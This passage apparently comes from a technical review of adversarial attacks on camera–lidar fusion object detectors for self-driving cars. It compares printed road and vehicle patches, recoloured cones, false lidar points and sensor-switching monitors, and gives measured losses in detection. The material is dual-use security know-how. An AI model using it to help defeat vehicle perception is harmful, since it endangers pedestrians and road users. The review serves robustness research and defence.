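In the earlier example, the camera has a weight of 0.3 and the lidar 0.7, the lidar feature is 2, and the next layer subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0.

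| | Camera feature | Fused value | Output of the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cameras missing | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Patch on the car | −4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The signal weakens without cameras but disappears with the patch, even though the camera has less than a third of the weight and the lidar feature is correct. The value of −4 is invented, and a real network has thousands of features and many layers, but the same principle applies.

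This also helps to explain why TransFusion's low reliance on cameras did not protect the followed vehicle. Its lidar stage probably found the vehicle as usual. The image stage then updated that candidate with features from the area around its box, where the patch was. A mask limits the image stage to this area, which keeps out a pattern on the road but not one on the vehicle. Images also help TransFusion choose its candidates, so the patch may have weakened this one before the image stage. Cheng and colleagues did not measure which effect mattered more.

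A fusion detector that relies little on its camera on average can still be strongly influenced by it on individual objects. Cheng and colleagues collected published scores for five of the six detectors with lidar alone and with both sensors.

| | Lidar only, mAP | Lidar and cameras, mAP | Gain from cameras | Target's score lost to object patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 69.2 | 69.9 | 0.7 | 83.3% |
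| BEVFusion-PKU | 64.9 | 67.9 | 3.0 | 76.4% |
| TransFusion | 65.5 | 68.9 | 3.4 | 89.2% |
| UVTR | 60.9 | 65.4 | 4.5 | 78.8% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 57.6 | 66.4 | 8.8 | 69.4% |

A small gain from cameras did not mean a small loss to the patch. BEVFusion-MIT gained the most from cameras but lost the least. The gain compares two separately trained networks, so it measures how much images add to accuracy, not how strongly the fusion network responds when they change. The clearest example is DeepInteraction, which gained the least. Its cameras add less than one point of mAP, but it lost 16% of its NDS when some camera frames were missing.

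*Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a fairer comparison of benign and deliberate image changes because it tests both on the same detector, BEVFusion-MIT, with the same frames and score. On the nuScenes validation set, medium-strength random noise lowered the detector's NDS from 71.4 to 68.7. Deliberate changes of at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, normally too small for people to see, lowered it by 10.0 points, to 61.4. The camera-only BEVFormer lost 30.6 points under the same deliberate changes, which suggests that lidar limits the damage without preventing it. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, BEVFusion-MIT scored 68.0 with completely black images, so it did better with those than with deliberately changed images that look almost normal.

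These results are failures by the single-sensor standard. A printed pattern hardly changes a lidar scan, so a lidar-only detector would probably have found the followed vehicle in most frames. Cheng and colleagues do not give a lidar-only score for that vehicle, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

### A printed patch and three pedestrians

All the results so far come from digitally altered images. For a physical test, Cheng and colleagues printed a road patch made for BEVFusion-PKU and laid it on a closed road. They photographed three people standing where pedestrians had stood in a nuScenes recording, using a phone on a tripod at about the height of the recording car's camera. The photographs replaced the front-camera images in 30 frames. The other five camera views and the lidar data still came from nuScenes.

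| Detection score | Original nuScenes images | New photographs, no patch | New photographs, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 1 | 0.685 | 0.693 | 0.194 |
| Pedestrian 2 | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.219 |
| Pedestrian 3 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.237 |
| Average | 0.673 | 0.672 | 0.217 |

The first two columns nearly agree, so the substitution itself did not disturb the detector. The patch lowered the average score by 68%, and by 62% in a repeat at a different time of day. The test shows that the pattern still works when it is printed and photographed in daylight through a real lens. It is much weaker evidence of how reliably the attack works, because it covers one detector, one place, three people and 30 frames, with no moving vehicle and no lidar scan of the actual scene. The borrowed lidar data are probably the smaller problem, since a flat sheet would barely show up in a scan.

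The team also tested the road patch in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. BEVFusion-PKU's average precision on pedestrians fell by between 53% and 66%, depending on the time of day.

The road patch works only at short range. In another test with nuScenes images and a larger pattern, the patch reduced BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% to 71% at 7 to 9 m, by 9% at 9.5 m, and by almost nothing at 10 m. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 9 m in about 0.65 s. It would normally have detected the pedestrians from much further away, and its tracker would still hold their positions. The patch is probably more dangerous to a vehicle that stops in front of it and then sets off, as at the traffic light in the recording. A patch on another vehicle moves with that vehicle, so it can affect detection for longer. In CARLA, such a patch cut DeepInteraction's score for the target by 90% at 5 m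 and 78% at 15 m.

Cheng and colleagues did not test a complete driving system. They note that open-source systems such as Apollo and Autoware merged the boxes from separate detectors instead of fusing features. In such a system, their attack would affect only the camera detector's boxes, and the outcome would depend on how much weight the merging step gives them. Autoware's default object detection uses lidar alone, so a printed pattern should have practically no effect on it. A system with separate detectors could also raise an alarm when they disagree.

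### Later and conflicting evidence

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that fusion networks that draw 2D boxes in the image usually resisted attacks on one sensor better than single-sensor networks did. The results of Cheng and colleagues only partly disagree, since their fusion detectors lost 79% of the target's score on average, compared with 90% for the camera-only BEVFormer, although TransFusion lost nearly as much, at 89%. Wang, Wu and colleagues also found that training a fusion network against attacks on one sensor often made it less robust, so hardening the camera input alone may not be a good fix.

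Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) made the most direct later check in *AdvMTO*. They tested BEVFusion-MIT, DeepInteraction and BEVFormer with a traffic cone inserted digitally into nuScenes recordings at 181 positions in 86 scenes. They kept only positions where all three detectors recognised the normal cone. Changing the cone's colours, but not its shape, lowered DeepInteraction's score for it by 95%, from 0.543 to 0.028. BEVFusion-MIT's score fell by 17%, from 0.443 to 0.368, and BEVFormer's fell from 0.793 to 0.103.

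As a control, Cui and colleagues recoloured the cone randomly, with about the same overall visual difference from the original. The average scores were 0.563 for DeepInteraction and 0.450 for BEVFusion-MIT, slightly higher than for the normal cone. The damage therefore came from the particular pattern, not from unusual colours alone, and a benchmark of random corruptions is very unlikely to contain that pattern.

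They also changed the cone's shape by up to 10 cm so that the change affected both sensors. They tested the detectors with the altered cone in the images only, in the lidar data only, or in both.

| Score for the cone | BEVFusion-MIT | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cone | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Altered cone in the images only | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Altered cone in the lidar data only | 0.241 | 0.366 |
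| Altered cone in both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

DeepInteraction almost loses the cone when only the images change, although its lidar data still show a normal one. BEVFusion-MIT loses more when the lidar data change. The two detectors rank the same way in the object patch test, where DeepInteraction lost more than BEVFusion-MIT (83% and 69%), and in MultiCorrupt, where DeepInteraction did worse with camera frames missing. For this pair, the benign MultiCorrupt test would have identified the detector more vulnerable to an altered object, though TransFusion doesn't fit that pattern.

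BEVFusion-MIT's loss of 17% is much smaller than its 69% in the earlier test. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Cui and colleagues used one cone design per detector for all scenes, limited how far its colours could change, and tested it in recordings not used to design it. Cheng and colleagues prepared their patch for one vehicle and tested it later in the same drive. The 69% figure may therefore overstate what an attacker could achieve against BEVFusion-MIT with a pattern meant to work in many places, although a cone is also a very different target from a vehicle.

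In the cone experiments, Cui and colleagues altered only the object whose score they measured, so they did not test the finding about road patches. They used only digital images and simulated lidar points, and left tests with a manufactured cone and real sensors to future work. A broader benchmark, *Unity is Strength?* (2024), compares seven fusion detectors and five single-sensor ones under six kinds of camera attack and five kinds of lidar attack. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues tested CMT, UniBEV or MoME, the detectors trained with missing sensors.

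## Does tolerance of sensor failure predict tolerance of attack?

In the patch experiments, a detector's score with missing cameras was a poor guide to how it responded to a printed pattern. There is still a reasonable argument that tolerance of failure ought to protect against attack:

1. An attack degrades the data of one sensor.
2. A detector that tolerates sensor failure can work without that sensor.
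3. So the detector survives the attack.

The argument holds only if the detector also stops using the attacked sensor, or at least relies on it less. When the software has marked a missing sensor as missing, this happens automatically because there is no data to use, but an attacked sensor keeps delivering data.

### Attacks on one sensor and on both

Most published attacks target one sensor. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few examined fusion. They see this as a gap in the research, not as evidence that fusion is safe. They also simulated a coordinated attack in which an infrared laser and false lidar points together produced a phantom object.

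An attacker doesn't need two devices to disturb both sensors, though, because changing an object's shape alters both the camera images and the lidar scan. Cui and colleagues tested this by inserting a cone into nuScenes recordings. Recolouring the cone pushed BEVFusion-MIT's score below the detection threshold of 0.3 in 23% of the positions where it had recognised the normal cone, and changing the shape as well raised that to 81%. DeepInteraction missed the cone in every position after recolouring alone.

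Changing both sensors' data doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds. Cui and colleagues also adapted MSF-ADV, a 2021 attack that optimises an object's shape against both sensors. It hid the cone from DeepInteraction in 73% of positions but from BEVFusion-MIT in only 3%. Cui and colleagues were adapting a rival method, and its developers might have got better results.

Some attacks tamper with only one sensor's data and use the other sensor as support. In the frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues published in 2022, the attacker places false lidar points inside the frustum of a real object. The frustum is the pyramid-shaped region of space that projects onto the object's box in the camera image. The false points then appear to match something in the genuine image, which makes the false object more believable. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network. According to the survey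 *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), the attack defeated all eight algorithms that Hallyburton and colleagues tested, including camera–lidar ones.

### Missing data and wrong data

Tolerant detectors work better without cameras than without lidar. CMT scores 61.7 mAP without cameras and 38.3 without lidar. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026), which presents another fusion detector, every model compared lost more accuracy from damaged lidar data than from damaged images. Even if a vehicle running CMT correctly ignores an attacked lidar, it loses almost half of its detection score.

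Modality dropout trains a network to work when a sensor's data is missing, but it doesn't teach the network to detect when the data is wrong and should be ignored. In the crosstalk test by Thai and colleagues, MoME would have done far better on images alone, but it didn't switch to them.

### Attacks that copy a fault

How well a detector's score under sensor faults predicts its tolerance of an attack depends on what the attack does to the data. Some attacks reproduce faults that could also happen by accident, while others add content designed to mislead the network.

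| Attack | Closest accidental fault | Does the fault score carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Old lidar frames with false timestamps | stuck lidar | yes, unless the detector uses timestamps to correct for delay |
| Sound or an extra lens that spoils the images | blurred or missing camera | mostly |
| Laser pulses that erase lidar returns | points missing from an object | mostly, for the same kind of object |
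| False lidar points in line with a real object | crosstalk | partly, because crosstalk points are not placed to match the images |
| Printed pattern or altered colours | none | hardly |

If an attack only removes information, the score with that sensor missing should be close to the worst case. A recent study of camera–radar detectors seems to show this, although it wasn't designed to. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) blurred or distorted the front-camera images of nuScenes in eight ways. Some imitate dust on the lens, and others imitate an extra lens in front of the camera or the motion blur that can occur when sound disturbs the camera's stabiliser. Zhou and colleagues call these attacks but didn't optimise any of them against a network, so the results are closer to those of a fault test.

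The table gives the mAP of their two object detectors under the strongest setting of five of the eight manipulations.

| | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 36.3 | 47.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 27.2 | 35.3 |
| Vertical motion blur | 27.2 | 35.4 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 27.1 | 35.3 |
| Radial blur | 27.1 | 35.4 |
| Extra lens | 27.0 | 36.6 |

The manipulations are quite different, but each detector scores nearly the same under them, about a quarter below its clean score. Stronger blur hardly lowers the score further. For example, RADIANT scores 27.2 under vertical motion blur at both the medium and the strongest setting. This is probably because the front camera has become useless while the other five cameras and the radar still work. If so, a single test with the front camera missing, which Zhou and colleagues did not run, would have predicted the result of nearly all these attacks.

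Changes to the radar data did much less harm. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's mAP from 57.5 to 55.9, and adding 50% false points lowered it to 53.7. CRN's clean score is different in the radar tests, so only the losses are comparable. Zhou and colleagues explain that camera–radar detectors usually find candidate objects in the images first, then keep only the radar points that match a candidate. This is TransFusion's arrangement, except that the camera takes the lidar's role. It filters out many false radar points, but also means radar can contribute little when the camera misses an object.

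### The worst moment and the worst place

Even when an attack copies a fault exactly, the benchmark score describes an average over frames and objects that nobody selected. If a fault affects a share $a$ of the frames, the average score is roughly

$$\bar S=(1-a)\,S+a\,s$$

where $S$ is the clean score and $s$ the score on the affected frames. An accident happens at an arbitrary time, so $\bar S$ is a fair summary of it. An attacker chooses which frames to affect, so the relevant number is $s$. In the frozen-lidar tests, $s$ was close to 0.

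The average can also hide a dangerous attack. If an attacker freezes the lidar for half a second as a pedestrian steps into the road, this affects 5 of the 36,000 scans the lidar makes in an hour. Even if the detector found nothing in those five scans, its average score over the hour would fall by only 0.014%.

The object failure test deletes the lidar points of randomly chosen objects, whereas an attacker would target a particular object, such as the car ahead. If the attacker erased that car's points, TransFusion would probably miss it, while MoME, whose score fell little in the test, would probably still detect it from the images. The test is useful for this type of attack if the developer interprets the result as a detection rate for affected objects.

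Choosing the place also has limits for the attacker, because an attack tuned for one distance can fail at another. Cui and colleagues tested one of their altered cones against the camera-only BEVFormer. The cone's detection score was 0.07 at 6.5 m, the distance they had tuned it for, but 0.60 at 10 m, well above the detection threshold. Against DeepInteraction, however, the altered cone's score stayed below 0.06 at every distance from 5 to 10 m.

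### Seven detectors under both kinds of test

The best evidence on optimised patterns comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested seven detectors under both image corruptions and attack. No later study seems to have run both tests on the newer camera–lidar detectors. The corruptions were twelve kinds of noise, blur and digital distortion at medium strength. For the attack in the table, the researchers covered a tenth of each object's image area with a pattern optimised for that object in that frame. The lidar data stayed clean. The percentages are calculated from their mAP scores.

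| | Clean mAP | Kept under corruption, average | Kept with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.2 | 99% | 69% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 68.5 | 96% | 42% |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 37.0 | 64% | 6% |
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.7 | 62% | 7% |
| BEVDepth (cameras only) | 33.2 | 52% | 5% |
| BEVDet (cameras only) | 29.2 | 46% | 4% |
| FCOS3D (cameras only) | 29.8 | 27% | 13% |

The corruption test correctly separates the two fusion detectors from the camera-only ones and ranks TransFusion above BEVFusion-MIT. But it does not predict the size of the loss under attack. BEVFusion-MIT loses 4% of its mAP under corruption and 58% with patches.

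Across all seven detectors, the rank correlation between tolerance of corruption and tolerance of patches is 0.61, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Among the five camera-only detectors, it is −0.1, and FCOS3D copes worst with corruption but best with patches. Five detectors are too few to rule out a relationship, but these results don't support one.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the weakness of BEVFormer and similar detectors to the top-down map. When they applied small optimised changes to whole images, the image features of BEVFormer and DETR3D changed by nearly the same amount, but BEVFormer's top-down map showed strong signals in empty areas, and the detector reported many objects that did not exist. A map of the whole surroundings makes a detector more stable under ordinary blur, but it gives an attacker more places to create false objects.

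The ranking of the two fusion detectors also changes with the attack. With a patch on one followed vehicle, Cheng and colleagues found that TransFusion lost more than BEVFusion-MIT. When Zhu and colleagues changed the images and the lidar points separately, BEVFusion-MIT did worse than TransFusion under the image changes but better under the point changes. Dong and colleagues had found a similar trade-off between FUTR3D and TransFusion under benign corruption. A benign test can therefore help predict how detectors compare under attack, because it shows which sensor each depends on more.

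### How specific the pattern has to be

An attacker could not print a new pattern for every object in every frame, so Zhu and colleagues also tried reusable patterns. The table gives NDS, again with patches of 10%. The second row is a zoom blur, the most severe of the twelve corruptions. The camera-only detectors score less than 3 mAP under it, so it is a good substitute for losing the cameras.

| NDS | BEVFusion-MIT | TransFusion |
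|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 71.4 | 70.9 |
| Images blurred until nearly useless | 67.7 | 70.0 |
| One pattern for each class of object | 67.7 | 69.7 |
| One pattern for each object, unchanged through a scene | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| A new pattern for each object in each frame | 49.5 | 60.1 |

An attack pattern that has to work on every car does about as much harm as useless camera images, so a detector's score without cameras is a good prediction of its score under that attack. A pattern made for one particular car does more harm, and someone could in principle print it. The more the attacker knows about the target, the less reliably the score without cameras predicts the score under attack.

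Zhu and colleagues optimised the patterns in the third row over the dataset for only three rounds, so an attacker who ran more rounds might find stronger ones.

### What a monitor could recover

Suppose a separate monitor watches the sensors and switches one off when it notices an attack. If it notices with probability $p$, the expected score during an attack is

$$E=p\,S_1+(1-p)\,S_a-c$$

where $S_1$ is the score with only the remaining sensor, $S_a$ is the score with the attacked sensor still in use, and $c$ is the cost of false alarms. Leaving out false alarms for the moment, the table works this out for BEVFusion-MIT under camera attacks. The value of $S_1$ is 68.0, the NDS that Xie and colleagues measured with black images, and the values of $p$ are invented.

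| Attack | $S_a$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern for each class | 67.7 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| One pattern for each object | 60.7 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| New pattern in each frame | 49.5 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 68.0 |

Tolerance of failure determines $S_1$, the best result the monitor can achieve, but has no direct effect on $p$ or $S_a$. The monitor gains at most 0.3 points against a reusable pattern, so it is hardly worth having in that case. It could recover most of the loss from the stronger attacks, but only if it detects them.

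The best result is much lower for a lidar attack. CMT scores 38.3 mAP when a monitor correctly switches off its lidar, so switching it off helps only if the attack would have pushed the score below that. Nobody seems to have published a score for CMT under attack.

False alarms cost performance in normal driving. Let $f$ be the share of normal frames with a false alarm, $a$ the share of frames under attack, and $S_2$ the clean score with both sensors. Charged to the attacked frames, the cost is

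$$c=f\,(S_2-S_1)\,\frac{1-a}{a}$$

For BEVFusion-MIT, $S_2-S_1$ is 3.4 points. Suppose the monitor raises one false alarm in a thousand frames and detects 90% of attacks that use one pattern for each object. It then has a net benefit on average only if at least one frame in about 1,900 is under attack. Attacks are surely much rarer than that, but the decision should not rest on averages, because an attacker will choose a frame in which detection matters far more than usual. A false alarm also does far more harm if it switches off the lidar rather than the cameras. For CMT, dropping the lidar lowers mAP by 32.0 points and dropping the cameras lowers it by 8.6.

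The probability $p$ also depends on the attack. A monitor can easily detect a black image, but a printed pattern appears in a sharp image that arrives on time. An attacker who knows about the monitor will choose attacks that it tends to miss, so a value of $p$ measured on accidental faults would be too optimistic. The attacker could also trigger the monitor to make the vehicle switch off a working lidar.

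### Which of two sensors to switch off

The formula assumes that the monitor switches off the right sensor. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring disagreement between two distance estimates as

$$e=\frac{|d_C-d_R|}{\sigma_C+\sigma_R}$$

where $d_C$ and $d_R$ are the distances from the camera and the radar, and $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_R$ their uncertainties. The same measure would work for lidar. If the camera network places a car at 30 m, give or take 3 m, and the lidar places it at 45 m, give or take 0.2 m, then $e$ is 4.7, a clear conflict. But the value is the same whether a pattern has misled the camera network or someone has moved the lidar points. The uncertainties don't settle the matter, because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, an attacked sensor can be confidently wrong.

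A wrong guess can be worse than no monitor. BEVFusion-MIT scores an NDS of zero without lidar, so if the monitor blames the lidar when the cameras are under attack, the vehicle detects nothing. Let $g$ be the probability that the monitor blames the right sensor. Acting on the alarm then helps only if

$$g\,S_1>S_a$$

$g$ has to exceed 60.7/68.0, or 89%, with one pattern for each object, and 73% with a new pattern in each frame. Random guessing, at 50%, falls short of both. A detector that can run on cameras alone would not drop to zero after a wrong guess, but it would then depend entirely on the attacked images. The patches that Zhu and colleagues fitted to each frame cut the NDS of the camera-only BEVFormer from 47.9 to 11.0.

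Always switching off the cameras would avoid wrong guesses about which sensor to trust as long as attackers targeted only cameras, but they would then have no reason to keep targeting them. The theory behind the health checks shows that a third sensor can help identify which of the two is wrong. Alternatively, Zhou and colleagues propose predicting the current scene from earlier frames and distrusting the sensor that differs more from the prediction, but they haven't built this.

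Past frames are a useful reference if the attack begins suddenly, but an altered object by the roadside has looked wrong since it first came into view. Cui and colleagues tested the difference on BEVFormer, which keeps a memory of past frames. When the current image showed an altered cone but the past frames showed a normal one, the score fell from 0.793 to 0.239. When the past frames also showed the altered cone, it fell to 0.103. The normal frames helped a little, but a detector approaching an altered cone on the road would not have them. Checks for disagreement between camera and lidar would also have difficulty with the frustum attack, because its false points agree with a real object in the image.

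### What image classification suggests

Researchers have studied the link between random and deliberate changes for longer in image classification, where a network only has to name the object in a picture. Nic Ford and colleagues found a close connection in 2019. Suppose the boundary between images that a network gets right and wrong is flat near a given picture. If random noise of strength $\sigma$ per pixel value causes an error with probability $\mu$, the nearest wrongly classified image lies at a distance of

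$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Ford and colleagues found that real networks come fairly close to this relationship. A network that makes fewer errors in noise should therefore also need a larger deliberate change to fail.

The formula also shows that a network can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail after a much smaller change whose direction an attacker has chosen. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, noise of strength 0.1 and an error rate of 1% under that noise, the nearest error is 0.23 away, but the noise moves the picture by about 39, roughly 170 times as far.

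This supports the optimistic argument more for small changes spread across an image than for patches, which can change a small area by any amount. The connection was also weaker for types of corruption other than noise. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise or on attacks made networks worse at recognising pictures in simulated fog or at low contrast.

In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise or blur, gave little or no robustness to natural differences between photographs. Zhu and colleagues' tests of detectors show a similar pattern. TransFusion kept more of its mAP than BEVFusion-MIT under the twelve synthetic corruptions but scored lower on real night recordings, at 39.8 against 43.9. If tolerance of synthetic faults is an uncertain guide to tolerance of real ones,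 it is unlikely to predict tolerance of attacks any better.

Mazda Moayeri and colleagues reported in 2022 that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples, can make a classifier rely more on incidental cues such as the background. The classifier then resists small deliberate changes to its input better but does worse when objects appear in unfamiliar surroundings. For a vehicle, that would mean better protection against attacks but worse detection on an unusual street.

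### Training a fusion detector against attacks

Wang, Wu and colleagues found a different trade-off when they adversarially trained camera–lidar networks. They built several versions of YOLOv4, a widely used network that draws 2D boxes in an image. One version received the lidar depths as extra image channels, while another processed images and depths separately and combined their features near the end. They tested all versions on 202 Waymo frames.

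Before adversarial training, the version that combined the data at the input resisted attacks on the whole image much better than the one that combined features late. Designs that join the sensors early usually cope worst with losing the lidar, so a test with missing sensors would suggest the opposite ranking.

Training against image attacks made the network less robust to lidar attacks. Training against lidar attacks usually made it less robust to image attacks, though the effect was smaller. A plausible reason for the larger effect is that image training makes the network rely less on images and more on lidar, so lidar attacks do more damage. After image training, the early-combining version also became less robust to attacks on the whole image unless the attack was very strong, and its clean mAP on Waymo fell from 36.1 to 20.0. On KITTI, the same training lowered clean mAP only from 47.8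 to 41.1.

Training against attacks on both sensors at once worked better, although the gain was small. The early-combining version became somewhat more robust to attacks on whole images and whole scans, but all the jointly trained networks became less robust to lidar attacks confined to cars. Training on attacks confined to the area of the cars usually gave better results than training on attacks on every pixel or point, even when the test attacks covered every pixel or point. It also reduced accuracy less. On KITTI, joint training of this kind lowered the early-combining version's clean mAP from 47.8 to 44.6.
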